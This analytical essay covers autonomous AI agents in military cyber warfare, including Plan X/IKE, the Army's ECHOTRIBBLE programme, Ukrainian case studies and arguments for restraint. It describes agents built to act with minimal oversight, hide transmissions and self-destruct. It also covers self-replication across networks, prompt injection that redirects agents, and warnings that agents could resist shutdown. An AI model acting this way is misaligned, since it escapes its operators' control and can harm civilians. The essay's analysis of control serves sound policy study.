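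That multiple is probably too high, because people are likely to have kept the hardest decisions for themselves. It also supports automating the work, but not removing supervision. A commander short of hackers could give each one a team of agents and still have a person approve anything destructive, unless the agents are cut off or must act too quickly to wait for approval.

### From Plan X to IKE

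In 2012 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced a programme to automate cyber operations, officially called Foundational Cyberwarfare and nicknamed Plan X. DARPA argued that fighting manually ignored a basic principle of cyberspace, that "it operates at machine speed, not human speed". According to the Center for Public Integrity, teams drew up plans on whiteboards, ran separate programs on separate computers and reported progress on handwritten slips of paper. Almost every unit could remember a tired hacker leaning on a whiteboard and erasing a battle plan.

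Plan X began as a display. Its developers tried hand gestures and three-dimensional projections, and considered a keyboard and mouse a sign of failure. They later turned to the more useful task of making the Pentagon's existing tools work on the same computers and run in quick succession. In 2015 Lt. Gen. Edward Cardon, then head of the Army's cyber forces, urged DARPA to go further and use the system to coordinate all cyber operations and help decide which attacks might work.

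The following year Cardon watched DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest in which programs attacked each other and defended themselves without human direction. The winner, Mayhem, chose when to attack its opponents and when to repair its own software. Cardon concluded that combining such a program with Plan X was "how you would conduct operations". Most of the audience did not know that Mayhem had stopped responding for part of the contest and had recovered on its own after the other teams refused to let its developers restart it.

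In December 2018 another Pentagon office took over Plan X, renamed it Project IKE and told the contractor to use machine learning for predictions. IKE tracked every keystroke of the 200 people working in Cyber Command's operations centre. It was meant to give one number for a proposed mission's likelihood of success and another for its risk of collateral damage, such as destroying civilian networks connected to the target.

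Those numbers mattered because getting approval often took longer than the hacking. A presidential order of October 2012 required a series of steps, including high-level White House meetings, before Cyber Command could attack. Cardon had to present plans full of unknowns, and the answer was usually no. He said the Obama administration approved only a handful of offensive operations because it feared the political repercussions. In September 2018 a new order let the defence secretary approve some kinds of operation without seeking higher approval. IKE was meant to make the remaining decisions easier by expressing the unknowns as percentages.

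Ben Buchanan of Georgetown University warned that people tend to trust a number because a computer produced it. A precise percentage can still be wrong, and a handful of past operations provides little data for checking it. If IKE gave each of ten operations a 90% chance of success when the true chance was 75%, eight or more would still succeed about half the time, so the results would often fail to reveal the mistake.

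If the odds were high enough, a commander might let IKE go ahead without further human intervention. Nobody was yet using it that way around 2020, though the technology made it feasible. Jeff Karrels of Two Six Labs, the main contractor, said "we are danger close" to it. The Pentagon classified the details after the project left DARPA, and its budget documents gave only the name and the cost, $27 million for 2020 and a requested $30.6 million for 2021. According to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), 2026 is the first year Cyber Command has dedicated funding for broader AI work, and it is using the money to test commercial products.

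### ECHOTRIBBLE

Unlike IKE, a planning system that involved people, the US Army's ECHOTRIBBLE programme is meant to produce agents that carry out the attack themselves, inside the enemy's network. Biddle (2026) revealed this in October in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, using documents he had obtained. Army Cyber Command runs the programme with its technology centre and the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center (CFIC), a non-profit in Augusta, Georgia, that connects the Army with companies. The programme's official name is the Agentic C2 Framework Tool. C2 usually stands for command and control, but hackers also use it for the channel through which they direct programs they have planted, which is probably the sense here.

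Some of the requirements were already public. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* describes a notice of 16 July on the federal contracting website that invited proposals for a tool to move through infrastructure by itself, find threats or targets and neutralise them. According to CFIC's project page, the tool must be stealthy and lightweight, work in contested, air-gapped and cloud systems, and "operate with minimal human oversight". *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts an example from slides from a vendors' event on 24 June. Starting from one laptop, the software looks for neighbouring devices and builds a version of itself to suit each one, in this case a Windows 11 PC, a desktop Apple computer and an iPad.

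The notice alone could also describe a defensive tool that hunts malware on the Army's own network. The evidence that the agents are mainly for attack comes from a question-and-answer document for vendors, which Biddle saw and Stanciuc's outlet did not. According to the document, neutralising a target can mean disabling it temporarily or permanently, or deleting it. The agents would report to the Army as little as possible and hide any transmissions they had to make. Once finished, they would destroy themselves, ideally before the victim noticed them. Operators could set triggers in advance to determine what the agents attack and where.

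Such a program would be both a worm and an autonomous agent. The Army's requirements are hard to meet together because software in an air-gapped network, like Kott's defender on a jammed vehicle, cannot reach the data centres where the most capable AI models run. An ECHOTRIBBLE agent would have to carry a small model or run a larger one on the enemy's computers, where the extra load might expose it. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* notes that agents in Anthropic's experiments could set up a model on other hardware and copy themselves across a network. But the iPad in the Army's example has much less computing power than a server, so this may not help everywhere the agent needs to go.

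Companies submitted 65 white papers. Five companies gave presentations to the Army's assessment team from 6 to 8 October, and on the last day the team chose one, which CFIC does not name. A statement of work and a contract were still to follow. According to the June slides, a prototype was due around 23 November, about six months after the start of work. Six months from the selection would be April 2027, so the November date looks unrealistic unless the developers began long before they had a contract. It is not known whether a working tool exists. Army Cyber Command did not answer Biddle's questions, including one about how it would prevent unintended damage, which outside experts fear most.

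Four days after the selection, Eubank said that his command was applying agents to missions that "operate and secure the network, defend the network, or attack the network", MeriTalk reports. In the same speech, he said that all the work had a human in the loop. In August he had said that the command had "not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf", according to DefenseScoop. He was describing current practice, so his statements do not contradict the plan for ECHOTRIBBLE. But nobody can approve the individual actions of a program built to report as little as possible. If people control ECHOTRIBBLE, they will do so mainly before launch, when they write the triggers.

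### When to strike and when to wait

An attacker who breaks into a command network early must still decide when to act. Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev (2014), in *Timing of Cyber Conflict*, modelled this choice for a single capability, such as a way into a system through a flaw its defenders have not found. In each period the attacker knows the current stakes but not future ones, and uses the capability whenever the stakes reach a threshold the attacker has set.

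The answer depends on two probabilities. Stealth, *S*, is the chance that a capability will still work in the next period if the attacker uses it now. Persistence, *P*, is the chance that it will still work in the next period if the attacker leaves it alone. Let *p* be the chance that the stake reaches the threshold, *G* the average stake when it does, and *w* the discount factor, which is the value of a gain in the next period relative to the same gain now. The value of holding the capability is then

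*V* = *p*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *p*)*wPV*.

With probability *p* the attacker strikes, gains *G* on average, and has a chance *S* of still holding something worth *V* in the next period. Otherwise the attacker gains nothing now and has a chance *P* of still holding it. Collecting the terms in *V* gives

*V* = *pG* ÷ (1 − *w*(*pS* + (1 − *p*)*P*)).

The best threshold is the one that makes *V* largest. Let the stake be the throw of a die, so that 1 to 6 are equally likely, and let *w* be 0.9. An attacker who waits for at least a 4 strikes in half of all periods, with an average stake of 5, so *pG* is 2.5. If *S* is 0.1 and *P* is 0.95, *V* is 2.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.525), or 4.74. The same calculation for every threshold gives these values:

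| Lowest stake at which the attacker strikes | *V* if *S* = 0.9 and *P* = 0.5 | *V* if *S* = 0.1 and *P* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.42 | 3.85 |
| 2 | 13.33 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 9.68 | 4.58 |
| 4 | 6.76 | 4.74 |
| 5 | 4.26 | 4.58 |
| 6 | 2.04 | 3.67 |

A capability that survives use but decays quickly when idle is best used at once, whatever the stake. Axelrod and Iliev thought Stuxnet roughly fit this description, because it was hard to detect in operation but relied on several flaws that the defenders might have fixed at any time. A capability that lasts well when idle but is likely to be exposed by its first use is worth saving until the stake reaches 4. The threshold need not be exact, since waiting for a 3 or a 5 loses about 3% of the value, while striking at every opportunity loses 19%.

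Agents that can find fresh access would change these numbers. A fragile capability that is likely to be exposed when used, with *S* at 0.1 and *P* at 0.5, has a best threshold of 2 and a *V* of 3.92. Suppose that an agent which loses access to the network finds another way in before the next period four times out of five. Persistence then rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.9. *V* rises to 4.55 and the best threshold to 4, which means it is now worth waiting for a more important occasion.

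If the agent also has a four-in-five chance of getting back in after an attack, stealth rises from 0.1 to 0.82, the best policy is to strike at any stake, and *V* rises to 13.36. This is the most attractive prospect for an advocate of autonomous attack, because the attacker can use the capability more than once. But defenders search hardest just after an attack, so a four-in-five chance of getting back in at that moment is probably far too optimistic.

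Looking for new routes is risky because each probe may trigger an alarm. If the search exposes the whole intrusion in one period out of three, persistence falls from 0.9 to 0.6. With stealth back at 0.1, the best threshold is 2 again and *V* is 3.99, hardly better than without the agent. An agent therefore adds almost nothing unless it finds new access quietly. Good defensive agents would make quiet searching harder and, by lowering persistence, would also give attackers a reason to use what they have sooner. At a stealth of 0.1, a fall in persistence from 0.95 to 0.5 lowers the best threshold from 4 to 2.

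The model treats each period's stake as independent of the last, but in war high-stakes periods tend to cluster once fighting starts. It also assumes that the attacker always knows the current stake, which is a more serious problem for an agent that works alone. An agent in an air-gapped network may detect a rise in traffic, but traffic also rises during an exercise. It cannot learn that the two governments agreed to a ceasefire an hour ago. If its owners have to tell it when to strike, it needs a communication link, and it was made autonomous mainly because it would not have one.

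Triggers written before launch solve only part of this. They can specify what to attack and where, and for a planned offensive they can include a date, because the attacker chooses when it begins. A force holding its access in reserve in case the enemy attacks first cannot set a date in advance.

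## The sceptics' case: what cyber attacks on command have achieved in war

Even if an agent reaches the right server at the right time, it is useful only if the disruption changes what the enemy's forces do. Sceptics doubt that it usually will. Their main evidence is Ukraine, which Russian hackers have been attacking since 2014 without a clear gain on the battlefield, although they know the country's language and equipment well. CNA (2023), an American defence research organisation, found that specialists still had no consensus on how to assess this record more than a year and a half into the full-scale invasion.

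### Speed, intensity and control

One explanation is that hacking works more like spying than bombing. *The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) calls it a form of subversion, in which the attacker secretly exploits flaws in a system that somebody else built and turns the system against its owner. This costs less than force and is easier to deny, but unlike bombing, it depends on secrecy. Defenders who discover an intruder can delete the code and repair the flaw, which usually ends the operation.

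The attacker has to find a suitable flaw, exploit it and take control of the system without being noticed, and keep control long enough to cause the intended effect. Maschmeyer argues that this work limits an operation's speed, intensity and control. Speed depends on the time from the start of the operation to its effect. Intensity covers the severity of harm to each target and the number of targets. Control is the attacker's command over the system and over the consequences of manipulating it.

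In this trilemma, an attacker who gains speed, intensity or control tends to lose some of the other two. An attacker who hurries has less time to study the target, and so is more likely to make mistakes and be discovered. More intense effects require deeper or wider access, which gives the defenders more chances to notice. More control requires longer study and usually fewer targets. An attacker can maximise at most two of the three. The makers of Stuxnet chose intensity and control, and needed about five years.

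An attack on a brigade's servers during a river crossing has to take effect within hours and stop the right orders. The attacker therefore needs both speed and control and, if Maschmeyer is right, will have to accept a low intensity, perhaps disrupting one server for a few minutes.

Self-spreading code reaches more machines with little extra effort, but each new infection adds a chance that someone will notice it. Suppose, for illustration, that each infected machine has an independent 1% chance of leading to discovery. Defenders would then have about a 10% chance of finding the code after ten infections and a 95% chance after 300. A Belarusian anti-virus firm discovered Stuxnet after it had spread far beyond the Iranian plant.

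Maschmeyer tested the argument on five disruptive operations against Ukraine from 2014 to 2017. He attributes four of them to Sandworm, a hacking group within the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Three of the five show the pattern best.

| Target | Preparation | Effect | Time to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, May 2014 | Two to three months | Computers down shortly before a presidential election | Between a few hours and 20 |
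| Power companies, December 2015 | 19 months | Blackout for 230,000 people | Six hours |
| Kyiv's power grid, December 2016 | 31 months | One substation off; attempt at lasting damage failed | 75 minutes |

The hackers who attacked the election commission overlooked its backups, and the vote went ahead. Before its 2015 attack on the power companies, Sandworm needed about five months to get from their office computers to the systems that control the grid, and another 14 to learn how to operate them. Its operators then disconnected some 30 substations by hand and erased data to slow the repair, but the companies' staff went back to manual switches. All the companies had detected the intrusion months earlier and none had acted on it, so the attack depended on luck as well as skill. In 2016 Sandworm brought software that could in theory have permanently damaged equipment, but the hackers had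 entered the equipment's addresses incorrectly, so the commands were meaningless.

The effects of the other two operations are harder to list as outages. BadRabbit (2017) took 12 months and stayed under control, but its effects were small. NotPetya (2017) took six months and measurably hurt Ukraine's economy, but it also did a great deal of damage its makers probably did not intend.

Five cases cannot prove a general law, and Maschmeyer's measure of preparation time overstates one of them. The 31 months before the second blackout include the 19 before the first, so the additional work took a year. More importantly, he judges success by whether an operation shifted the balance of power between two countries, and by that standard a six-hour blackout is negligible. But a brigade that has to move a company to a river crossing could lose the battle if it had no communications for six hours. None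 of the five operations targeted a military headquarters, and Maschmeyer found no sign that Russia coordinated them with its fighting in the Donbas. They are good evidence that disruption is slow to prepare and quick to repair, but weaker evidence that a short disruption is useless.

Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, objected that the verdict that cyber operations have limited use ignored several important factors. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replied that all operations relying on secret exploitation face the trade-off, and that they work less well the more important and urgent the goal. If so, attacks on command in battle are among the least promising uses of such operations, because few goals are more urgent.

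### A statistical test

Kostyuk and Zhukov, two political scientists at the University of Michigan, looked for an effect of cyber attacks on the fighting in Ukraine. For *Invisible Digital Front* (2017), they collected 1,841 cyber attacks by the two sides between August 2013 and February 2016, and 26,289 violent events in the Donbas between February 2014 and February 2016. They took the cyber attacks from press reports, the hackers' own claims and a security firm's data on unusual internet traffic. To reduce false reports, they kept only events that more than one source mentioned. Most of the cyber attacks were simple ones that overloaded or defaced a website.

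They then counted, for each day, the government's violent acts, the rebels' violent acts, the cyber attacks by the government's supporters and those by the rebels' supporters. If hacking disrupts an enemy's operations, his violence should fall in the days after a surge of attacks. If it provokes him, his violence should rise. They used a vector autoregression, a model that predicts each count from the recent values of all four:

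*Y*ₜ = *B*₁*Y*ₜ₋₁ + … + *B*ₚ*Y*ₜ₋ₚ + *GX*ₜ + *μ*₀ + *μ*₁*t* + *e*ₜ.

*Y*ₜ is the list of four counts on day *t*, and *p* is the number of earlier days in the model. Each *B* is a table of 16 numbers that measure how strongly each count on an earlier day predicts each count on day *t*. *X*ₜ marks holidays, elections and ceasefires, which may affect both hacking and fighting, and *G* measures their influence. The next two terms allow for a constant level and a steady trend, and *e*ₜ is the part the model does not explain.

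The main analysis covers about 280 days of heavy fighting, from May 2014 to February 2015. Government attacks rose after a surge in rebel attacks and peaked about two days later, while the rebels responded to government surges at once. Over 30 days, shocks in rebel violence accounted for 7% of the variation in government violence, and shocks in government violence for 12% of the variation in rebel violence. Shocks in cyber attacks accounted for at most 2%. Kostyuk and Zhukov could not distinguish the effect of cyber attacks on the fighting from zero, and they found that the hackers did not respond to each other.

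The result held when the researchers used only Russian or only Ukrainian reports of violence, separated the kinds of cyber attack, or extended the period to two years. It also held in data from Syria's civil war, which covered 682 cyber attacks and 9,282 acts of violence between 2011 and 2016.

The test could detect a general effect of hacking on the level of violence, and there was none. But it could easily miss the effect of an attack on command, which matters most here. The data contain about 36 violent events a day across the Donbas. If hackers had delayed one company's orders by half an hour, the daily count would hardly have moved, even if the company had lost its position as a result. A secret intrusion into a headquarters would not have reached the press, and many of the recorded hackers were volunteers who had no part in military planning.

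The 14 participants and specialists whom Kostyuk and Zhukov interviewed gave several reasons for the failure. Ukraine's security service had little money for hacking and did not want to work with the volunteers. Many industrial systems were offline. Some interviewees doubted that Russia had seriously tried, because Ukraine's networks ran largely on Russian hardware and software, and Moscow might have lost a good source of intelligence by attacking them. Kostyuk and Zhukov thought that the failure might be temporary, and compared hacking with air power in the First World War, when armies used aircraft for reconnaissance but had not learned to support troops with them.

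### The first nine months of the 2022 invasion

Russia had a much better reason to try in February 2022, and many observers expected it to. Some predicted a cyber war alongside the physical one and others a cyber war instead of it, but the attacks fell far short of both predictions (Kostyuk and Gartzke 2022, *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia’s Invasion*).

The effort was nevertheless large. Bateman's (2022) study for the Carnegie Endowment, *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, covers the first nine months of the war. He separates espionage from "cyber fires", operations that disrupt, destroy or manipulate data or systems. According to Microsoft figures he cites, Russian hackers launched destructive attacks on 22 Ukrainian organisations in the first week. The average fell to about three a week over the next five weeks, and to one a week from mid-April to late June.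 Microsoft also found four new kinds of destructive software in the first week, but none between early April and late June.

Bateman compares this with the physical war, in which Russia at times fired hundreds of missiles and thousands of artillery rounds in a week. The contrast is clearest for electricity. In April 2022 the GRU tried to cut power to 1.5 to 2 million people, by a Ukrainian official's estimate, but defenders stopped the attack in progress. In November, after a series of physical strikes, President Zelenskyy said 4.5 million people had no power. Bateman also found no publicly known case of Russian hackers directly disrupting military equipment in the field, though The Economist had reported that they had penetrated and disrupted some unspecified military networks or equipment.

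He thinks Russia's wartime hacking was probably meant mainly for espionage, but that the spying brought little military benefit either. Russian artillery, for instance, seems to have found its targets mostly with drones.

Some officials disagree. In April 2022, David Cattler and Daniel Black, who worked in NATO intelligence, called cyber operations Russia's "biggest military success to date". Bateman points out that the two sides disagree partly because they judge success by different standards. Sceptics ask whether hackers paralysed Ukraine, a test almost no operation could pass. Their opponents often count any sign of coordination with troops as a success, even if it achieved nothing.

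Bateman's evidence also has gaps. Ukraine had reasons to hide its losses, and the technology companies that helped to defend it had reasons to advertise their success. He argues that Ukraine could hardly have hidden many serious incidents, because researchers documented Russian jamming in detail, which Ukraine might also have preferred to keep quiet. This is a reasonable inference about large numbers of incidents, but it doesn't rule out one or two important ones.

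Several causes probably worked together. Bateman considers the most important to be Russia's limited capacity, its armed forces' poor planning, and an exceptional defence by Ukraine with foreign help. Russia's limited capacity matters most for the argument about agents. Russia could apparently keep up the initial pace for a few weeks at most, and Bateman suggests that a force in this position attack in short waves and rebuild its stock of tools between them.

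### Viasat

The best candidate for a cyber attack that hurt military command in this war came about an hour before Russian troops crossed into Ukraine on 24 February 2022. GRU hackers had entered the management network of KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat. From there they sent instructions that overwrote essential data in the memory of a large number of modems. The modems could no longer connect, although the damage was not permanent.

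Several thousand customers in Ukraine, including the armed forces and police, lost their connection, as did tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. Some equipment was soon working again, but other modems were still offline more than two weeks later, and Viasat had to ship tens of thousands of replacements.

Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber security official, first spoke of "a really huge loss in communications in the very beginning of war". A spokeswoman for his agency then said it had no information that military communications had suffered. Zhora later explained that the army used Viasat only as a backup and that its main landlines had kept working. All three statements may be true if the first was about civilian communications, but the government had an interest in playing down the damage.

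Officers who defended Kyiv described worse disruption. They said the Russians had completely jammed their communications and satellite networks, which kept drones on the ground and cut commanders off from soldiers at the front. They did not mention the Viasat hack. Bateman points out that troops under fire may not have been able to tell its effects from those of jamming, and that a backup becomes important when the main links fail. He considers it plausible but unconfirmed that the hack made the situation worse. That seems about right, and it means nobody can say how much of the disruption jamming alone would have caused.

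The Viasat attack doesn't fit a strict reading of the trilemma easily, because it was large, happened on time and took some victims weeks to undo. The GRU apparently lacked control over who suffered, since most of the victims were outside Ukraine. The timing suggests careful preparation, but how long that took is unknown. There is no sign that the software made its own choices. People picked the target and the hour, and the modems carried out the commands they received.

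Attacks on Ukraine's ordinary internet providers had shorter effects. Triolan was attacked on the day of the invasion and again on 9 March, and each attack disrupted service for perhaps one or two days. Ukrtelecom, the largest landline provider, lost 85% of its connectivity later in March and restored most of it by the next day. The company caused part of that loss itself by restricting service to private customers so that the armed forces and critical services could stay connected. The government said military operations were unaffected.

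### A radar screen over Syria

If the usual story about Israel's 2007 raid on Syria is true, the raid is a much better example than Viasat of what a cyber attack on command can do. On the night of 5 to 6 September, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near Deir ez-Zor that the American government later identified as a nuclear reactor. Syria's air defences failed to stop them. According to the usual story, the Israelis had broken into the air defence network and made its screens show an empty sky, and the operators trusted this false data during the raid.

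The sourcing is poor. Aviation Week, an American trade magazine, cited unnamed industry sources and retired officers when it reported that autumn that Israel had used a technology similar to Suter, an American system for getting into air defence networks from the air. Richard Clarke and Robert Knake made the story famous in their book *Cyber War* (2010), but they offered three explanations of how the attack might have worked (signals from a drone, a trapdoor hidden in the software, or a tapped cable), which suggests they did not know what had happened. The magazine also reported that Israel had jammed and bombed a Syrian radar site, which could account for much of the silence without any hacking. Israel did not officially acknowledge even the raid until 2018.

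The disruption, whatever caused it, had to last only while the aircraft were within reach of the defences. Nobody has published a reliable account of the preparation, and none of the accounts that exist depends on software that chose its own actions. The raid shows how valuable a short disruption can be when aircraft are ready to exploit it, but it is not good evidence that a cyber attack caused the disruption.

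### Malware on soldiers' tablets

Ukrainian officers use Android tablets and phones to see the battlefield and plan operations. In August 2023 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said it had blocked an attempt by Sandworm to get into these systems. Later that month Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published an analysis of the malware, which they called Infamous Chisel.

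The malware gave the hackers lasting access to an infected device, searched for useful files, including data from applications that only the Ukrainian military uses, and sent what it found to its operators through an anonymising network. It did not disrupt anything. According to the SBU, Russian troops had captured tablets on the battlefield, and the hackers studied these to find a way to the rest. The preparation therefore depended on soldiers first getting hold of a device.

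The SBU says it stopped the operation before the hackers got what they wanted, and no independent account of the losses exists. The malware was a bot rather than an agent, because it searched for set types of file and reported on fixed timers. The allied agencies noted that its makers had made little effort to hide it. The tablets were an excellent target because they hold much of the information commanders use to follow the battle. Yet Sandworm used its access to copy the map rather than try to falsify it. Perhaps it lacked the means to falsify it, or perhaps Russia gained more from knowing Ukrainian positions than it would have from misleading the users of a few tablets.

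### Venezuela and Iran in 2026

The most recent cases are American. In January 2026 US forces entered Caracas to seize President Nicolás Maduro, in an operation called Absolute Resolve. *The End of the Gray Zone* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which calls the operation Southern Spear, reports that cyber effects formed part of it and that the city briefly lost power as the troops came in. The paper credits the cyber attack with good timing and predictability, but notes that it happened once, against a much weaker opponent, and that special forces still had to do the decisive work. It also mentions reports that the Pentagon had Anthropic's AI model Claude on its classified networks during the operation. What the model did there is unclear, and having it on a network does not mean letting it attack.

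There is even less public evidence of what cyber attacks achieved in Epic Fury, the American operation against Iran. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* cites both operations as proof that cyber attacks are an increasingly important addition to physical force. It does not say which Iranian systems the attackers disrupted or for how long.

There is no public account of how either operation was prepared, and no evidence that either used autonomous attack software. The Caracas operation weakens the broad claim that hackers can't deliver an effect when troops need it. But it fits the narrower claim, which Bahrami and colleagues accept, that cyber attacks before AI helped mainly when one side was far stronger and had its troops or aircraft ready.

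### What agents would and would not remove

The usual reply to the sceptics is that this record reflects the limits of human hackers, who are scarce, need months to study a target and must build new tools when defenders discover the old ones. Just Security bases this argument on Bateman's finding that Russia's attacks soon became fewer and cruder. A highly autonomous agent might do the work of a whole organisation, with many copies running in parallel. The AI-run espionage campaign of 2025 is an early sign that states want such agents.

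Bahrami and colleagues go further and argue that AI can relax all three limits in the trilemma. An agent could regain access after an update shut it out, and write new attack code as fast as defenders expose the old. They leave open whether this would break the trilemma or only shift it, so that attackers still face the trade-off but do better on all three counts. The two lead authors have an interest in the matter, since Daria Bahrami works for Dreadnode, which builds offensive cyber agents, and Amy Chang works on AI security at Cisco.

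Bahrami and colleagues' best evidence is a series of attacks on Iran that they attribute to Israel. In October 2021 hackers disabled about 80% of the country's more than 4,300 petrol stations, and in December 2023 they disabled about 70%, although Iran had had two years to improve its defences. In June 2025 hackers struck a bank linked to the Revolutionary Guards four days after Israeli air strikes began. Bahrami and colleagues infer that AI helps Israel maintain so much hidden access, reasoning that the work would exceed human capacity. This inference is weak, because the first attack came before capable AI agents existed, so people could evidently do at least that much without them. The system the paper cites is also a language model for Arabic, while Iran's main language is Persian. The attacks count against the sceptics because they show that a patient and skilled state can strike when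 it chooses, but they do not show that agents made this possible.

Preparation time is the limit that agents would ease most. Sandworm spent 14 of its 19 months learning to operate the grid's control systems. If an agent had learned this in two weeks and the other steps had taken just as long, the operation would still have taken five and a half months. That is too slow to use against a headquarters that moves every few days, so the agent would have to speed up the break-in as well. Some delays would remain, because an agent cannot make a soldier capture a tablet or a technician connect an infected machine to an isolated network.

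A larger supply of attackers would also make it possible to keep attacking. Bahrami and colleagues propose to compare the speed of attack with the speed of recovery, since a system that goes down again as soon as it is repaired is as good as destroyed. A simple formula gives an idea of the numbers. If an attacker disables *a* systems a day and each takes *r* days to repair, the average number out of action is

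*N* = *a* × *r*.

To keep 20 command servers down when each repair takes six hours, the attacker needs 80 successful attacks a day. No team of human hackers is publicly known to have come near that rate, and the reply is right that agents might. But defenders with agents of their own could shorten the repair. If it took 15 minutes, the attacker would need 1,920 successes a day. Bahrami and colleagues accept that AI helps both sides. They expect the attacker to gain more for now, because he needs only one way in and does not have to follow the procurement and compliance rules that slow the defender. But needing only one way in is less of an advantage when he has to get in 80 times a day.

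Attackers who used agents would still need secrecy. Discovery of one agent can expose every copy that shares its method, and an agent that varies its methods has to be more active on the network, which makes it easier to notice. Maschmeyer allowed that in rare cases an operation can achieve speed, intensity and control together, because the hackers are both exceptionally skilled and exceptionally lucky. Attackers would still need that luck even if AI made the skill common, as it may.

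Whether an agent would improve control depends on what the attacker is trying to control. An agent may well command the target system better than a person working from a fixed plan. In 2016 Sandworm's software sent its commands to the wrong addresses and did not correct itself. An agent that checked whether each command had worked might have detected the error and tried again, and Ukraine might then have had damaged equipment instead of a 75-minute blackout. The consequences beyond the target are harder to control. Before disabling a machine, the agent would need to know who else depends on it, and the network often doesn't contain this information. Just Security warns that such agents could also drift from their objectives, fall under an adversary's influence or resist attempts to shut them down. Even without these failures, an agent ordered to cut off Ukrainian troops might have disabled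 the same modems across Europe before anyone at the GRU could object.

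## The case for restraint

Advocates of restraint fear that an agent may work very well at something its owners did not intend, whereas the sceptics doubt that agents would work. Enn Tyugu, a computer scientist at Tallinn University of Technology, made this argument in *Command and Control of Cyber Weapons*, a paper in *2012 4th International Conference on Cyber Conflict*, the proceedings of the yearly meeting at NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn.

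In Tyugu's account, an intelligent cyber weapon receives a general goal and a few opening commands, then works out the detailed plan itself. It can make mistakes in interpreting the commands, judging its situation or deciding what is most urgent. The more intelligent the software is, the harder it is to control, and formal methods cannot in practice verify that it is safe. Groups of agents make control more difficult because they divide tasks among themselves and people see only part of their communication. Tyugu concludes that the makers of these weapons must guarantee control over them in all circumstances.

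A strict reading of that conclusion would rule out the weapons, because he has just said that no one can prove them safe. Yet he asks only for tight constraints on what agents may do, careful testing, and perhaps a built-in way to destroy them from outside.

### Misreading an order

Tyugu expected misread commands to be perhaps the most common failure and in principle the easiest to avoid. If commands come in a fixed format, engineers can check in advance that each has only one meaning. Code with fixed rules rarely misreads commands, but it carries out any valid command, no matter who sends it. This weakness can also be useful. In 2011 American authorities, acting under a court order, took control of the servers that directed a criminal botnet called Coreflood and used them to shut down the malware on infected computers.

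Most of today's agents run on large language models, which take orders in ordinary language, the opposite of what Tyugu advised. Such orders leave the agent to interpret what they cover. An agent told to "neutralise threats" that has disabled a command server, for example, has to decide whether the backup at a civilian provider is a threat too. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning in Montreal, says it is extremely dangerous to use current methods to build autonomous systems for neutralising threats, according to Interia's *USA chce AI do cyberataków na wrogów. Ma sama "neutralizować zagrożenia"*, a Polish news report on ECHOTRIBBLE.

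An enemy can also give an agent instructions. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) explains that a language model receives its instructions and the text it is working on as one stream, and cannot reliably tell them apart. Text planted in a file or log may therefore redirect the agent, a trick known as prompt injection. Researchers from three leading AI companies defeated 12 published defences, with success rates above 90%. The best models do much better in their makers' own tests, where about 1% of attempts succeed. But if attempts were independent, a hundred of them would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and the owner of a network can plant a hundred texts in it. So the premise that an enemy can instruct an agent, which mattered little for the software of 2012, is now one of the best supported.

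### Misreading the situation

Any program can misinterpret its situation, as when a blocking script treats mistyped passwords as an attack. An enemy can also cause such errors. Tyugu cites the American RQ-170 drone that Iran reportedly captured in 2011, possibly by feeding it false GPS positions.

When fixed-rule code is wrong, it still does one of the few things its makers wrote into it. A planning agent can check a doubtful reading before it acts, so it may be wrong less often, but when it is wrong it can do something nobody listed. Suppose a script errs in 5% of cases and each error does 2 units of damage, while an agent errs in 0.5% of cases and each error does 40 units on average. The agent errs a tenth as often but does twice as much damage overall, 0.2 units per case against 0.1. Tyugu's argument is about what owners can rule out, so a low error rate does not answer it unless they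 can also limit the worst error.

He also worries about priorities, which he compares to emotions. An agent may have many priorities that determine which goals it picks and how it reacts. Its designers could sort them into a much smaller number of groups and let a single function of the agent's state set all the priorities in each group. With 300 priorities in five equal groups, one false alarm could shift 60 of them together, and the agent would behave like someone in a panic. He was guessing about future designs. Language models have no such list of functions, and in one respect this is worse, because their makers cannot simply read off what the agent will put first.

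In the same volume, Robert Fanelli and Gregory Conti, of US Cyber Command and the US Military Academy, argue that attackers can direct and contain a cyber weapon's effects. Before it acts, the weapon can check a machine's hardware and serial numbers, its software and language settings, its user accounts, and start and stop conditions set by the weapon's operators. They apply the method to Stuxnet, which is a good fit because the worm checked for its target's equipment.

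This works well for code with fixed rules whose makers know the target. But a commander wants a planning agent mainly when that knowledge is missing. The commander could still let the agent search freely and forbid it to damage anything that does not match the list, but the list would not limit which machines the agent passes through as it searches.

### Proof and testing

Formally verifying a program means proving that it follows a stated rule in every situation it can encounter. This is easy for the blocking script. But an agent that chooses among ten actions at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences of actions, and checking a million of them per second would take about three million years.

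Proofs do not always have to go through every case, though, and engineers need not prove anything about the planner. They can put a small guard program between the agent and the network to block changes to any machine outside an approved list, and then verify the guard. Tyugu writes that it will be impossible to verify that agents obey their constraints, which is too pessimistic when the constraint is a list of approved machines. He is right about a constraint such as "do not harm civilians", because no simple guard can recognise the harm. A guard is also much more dependable on a friendly vehicle than on an enemy's server, where the enemy can tamper with it.

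Testing gives weaker assurance than proof. A run of 1,000 trials without a failure shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. An agent with a rate just under that would still fail about three times on 1,000 machines. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the real network, but Dotterrer and colleagues describe agents that succeeded in emulated networks and found nothing on live ones.

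### Agents in groups

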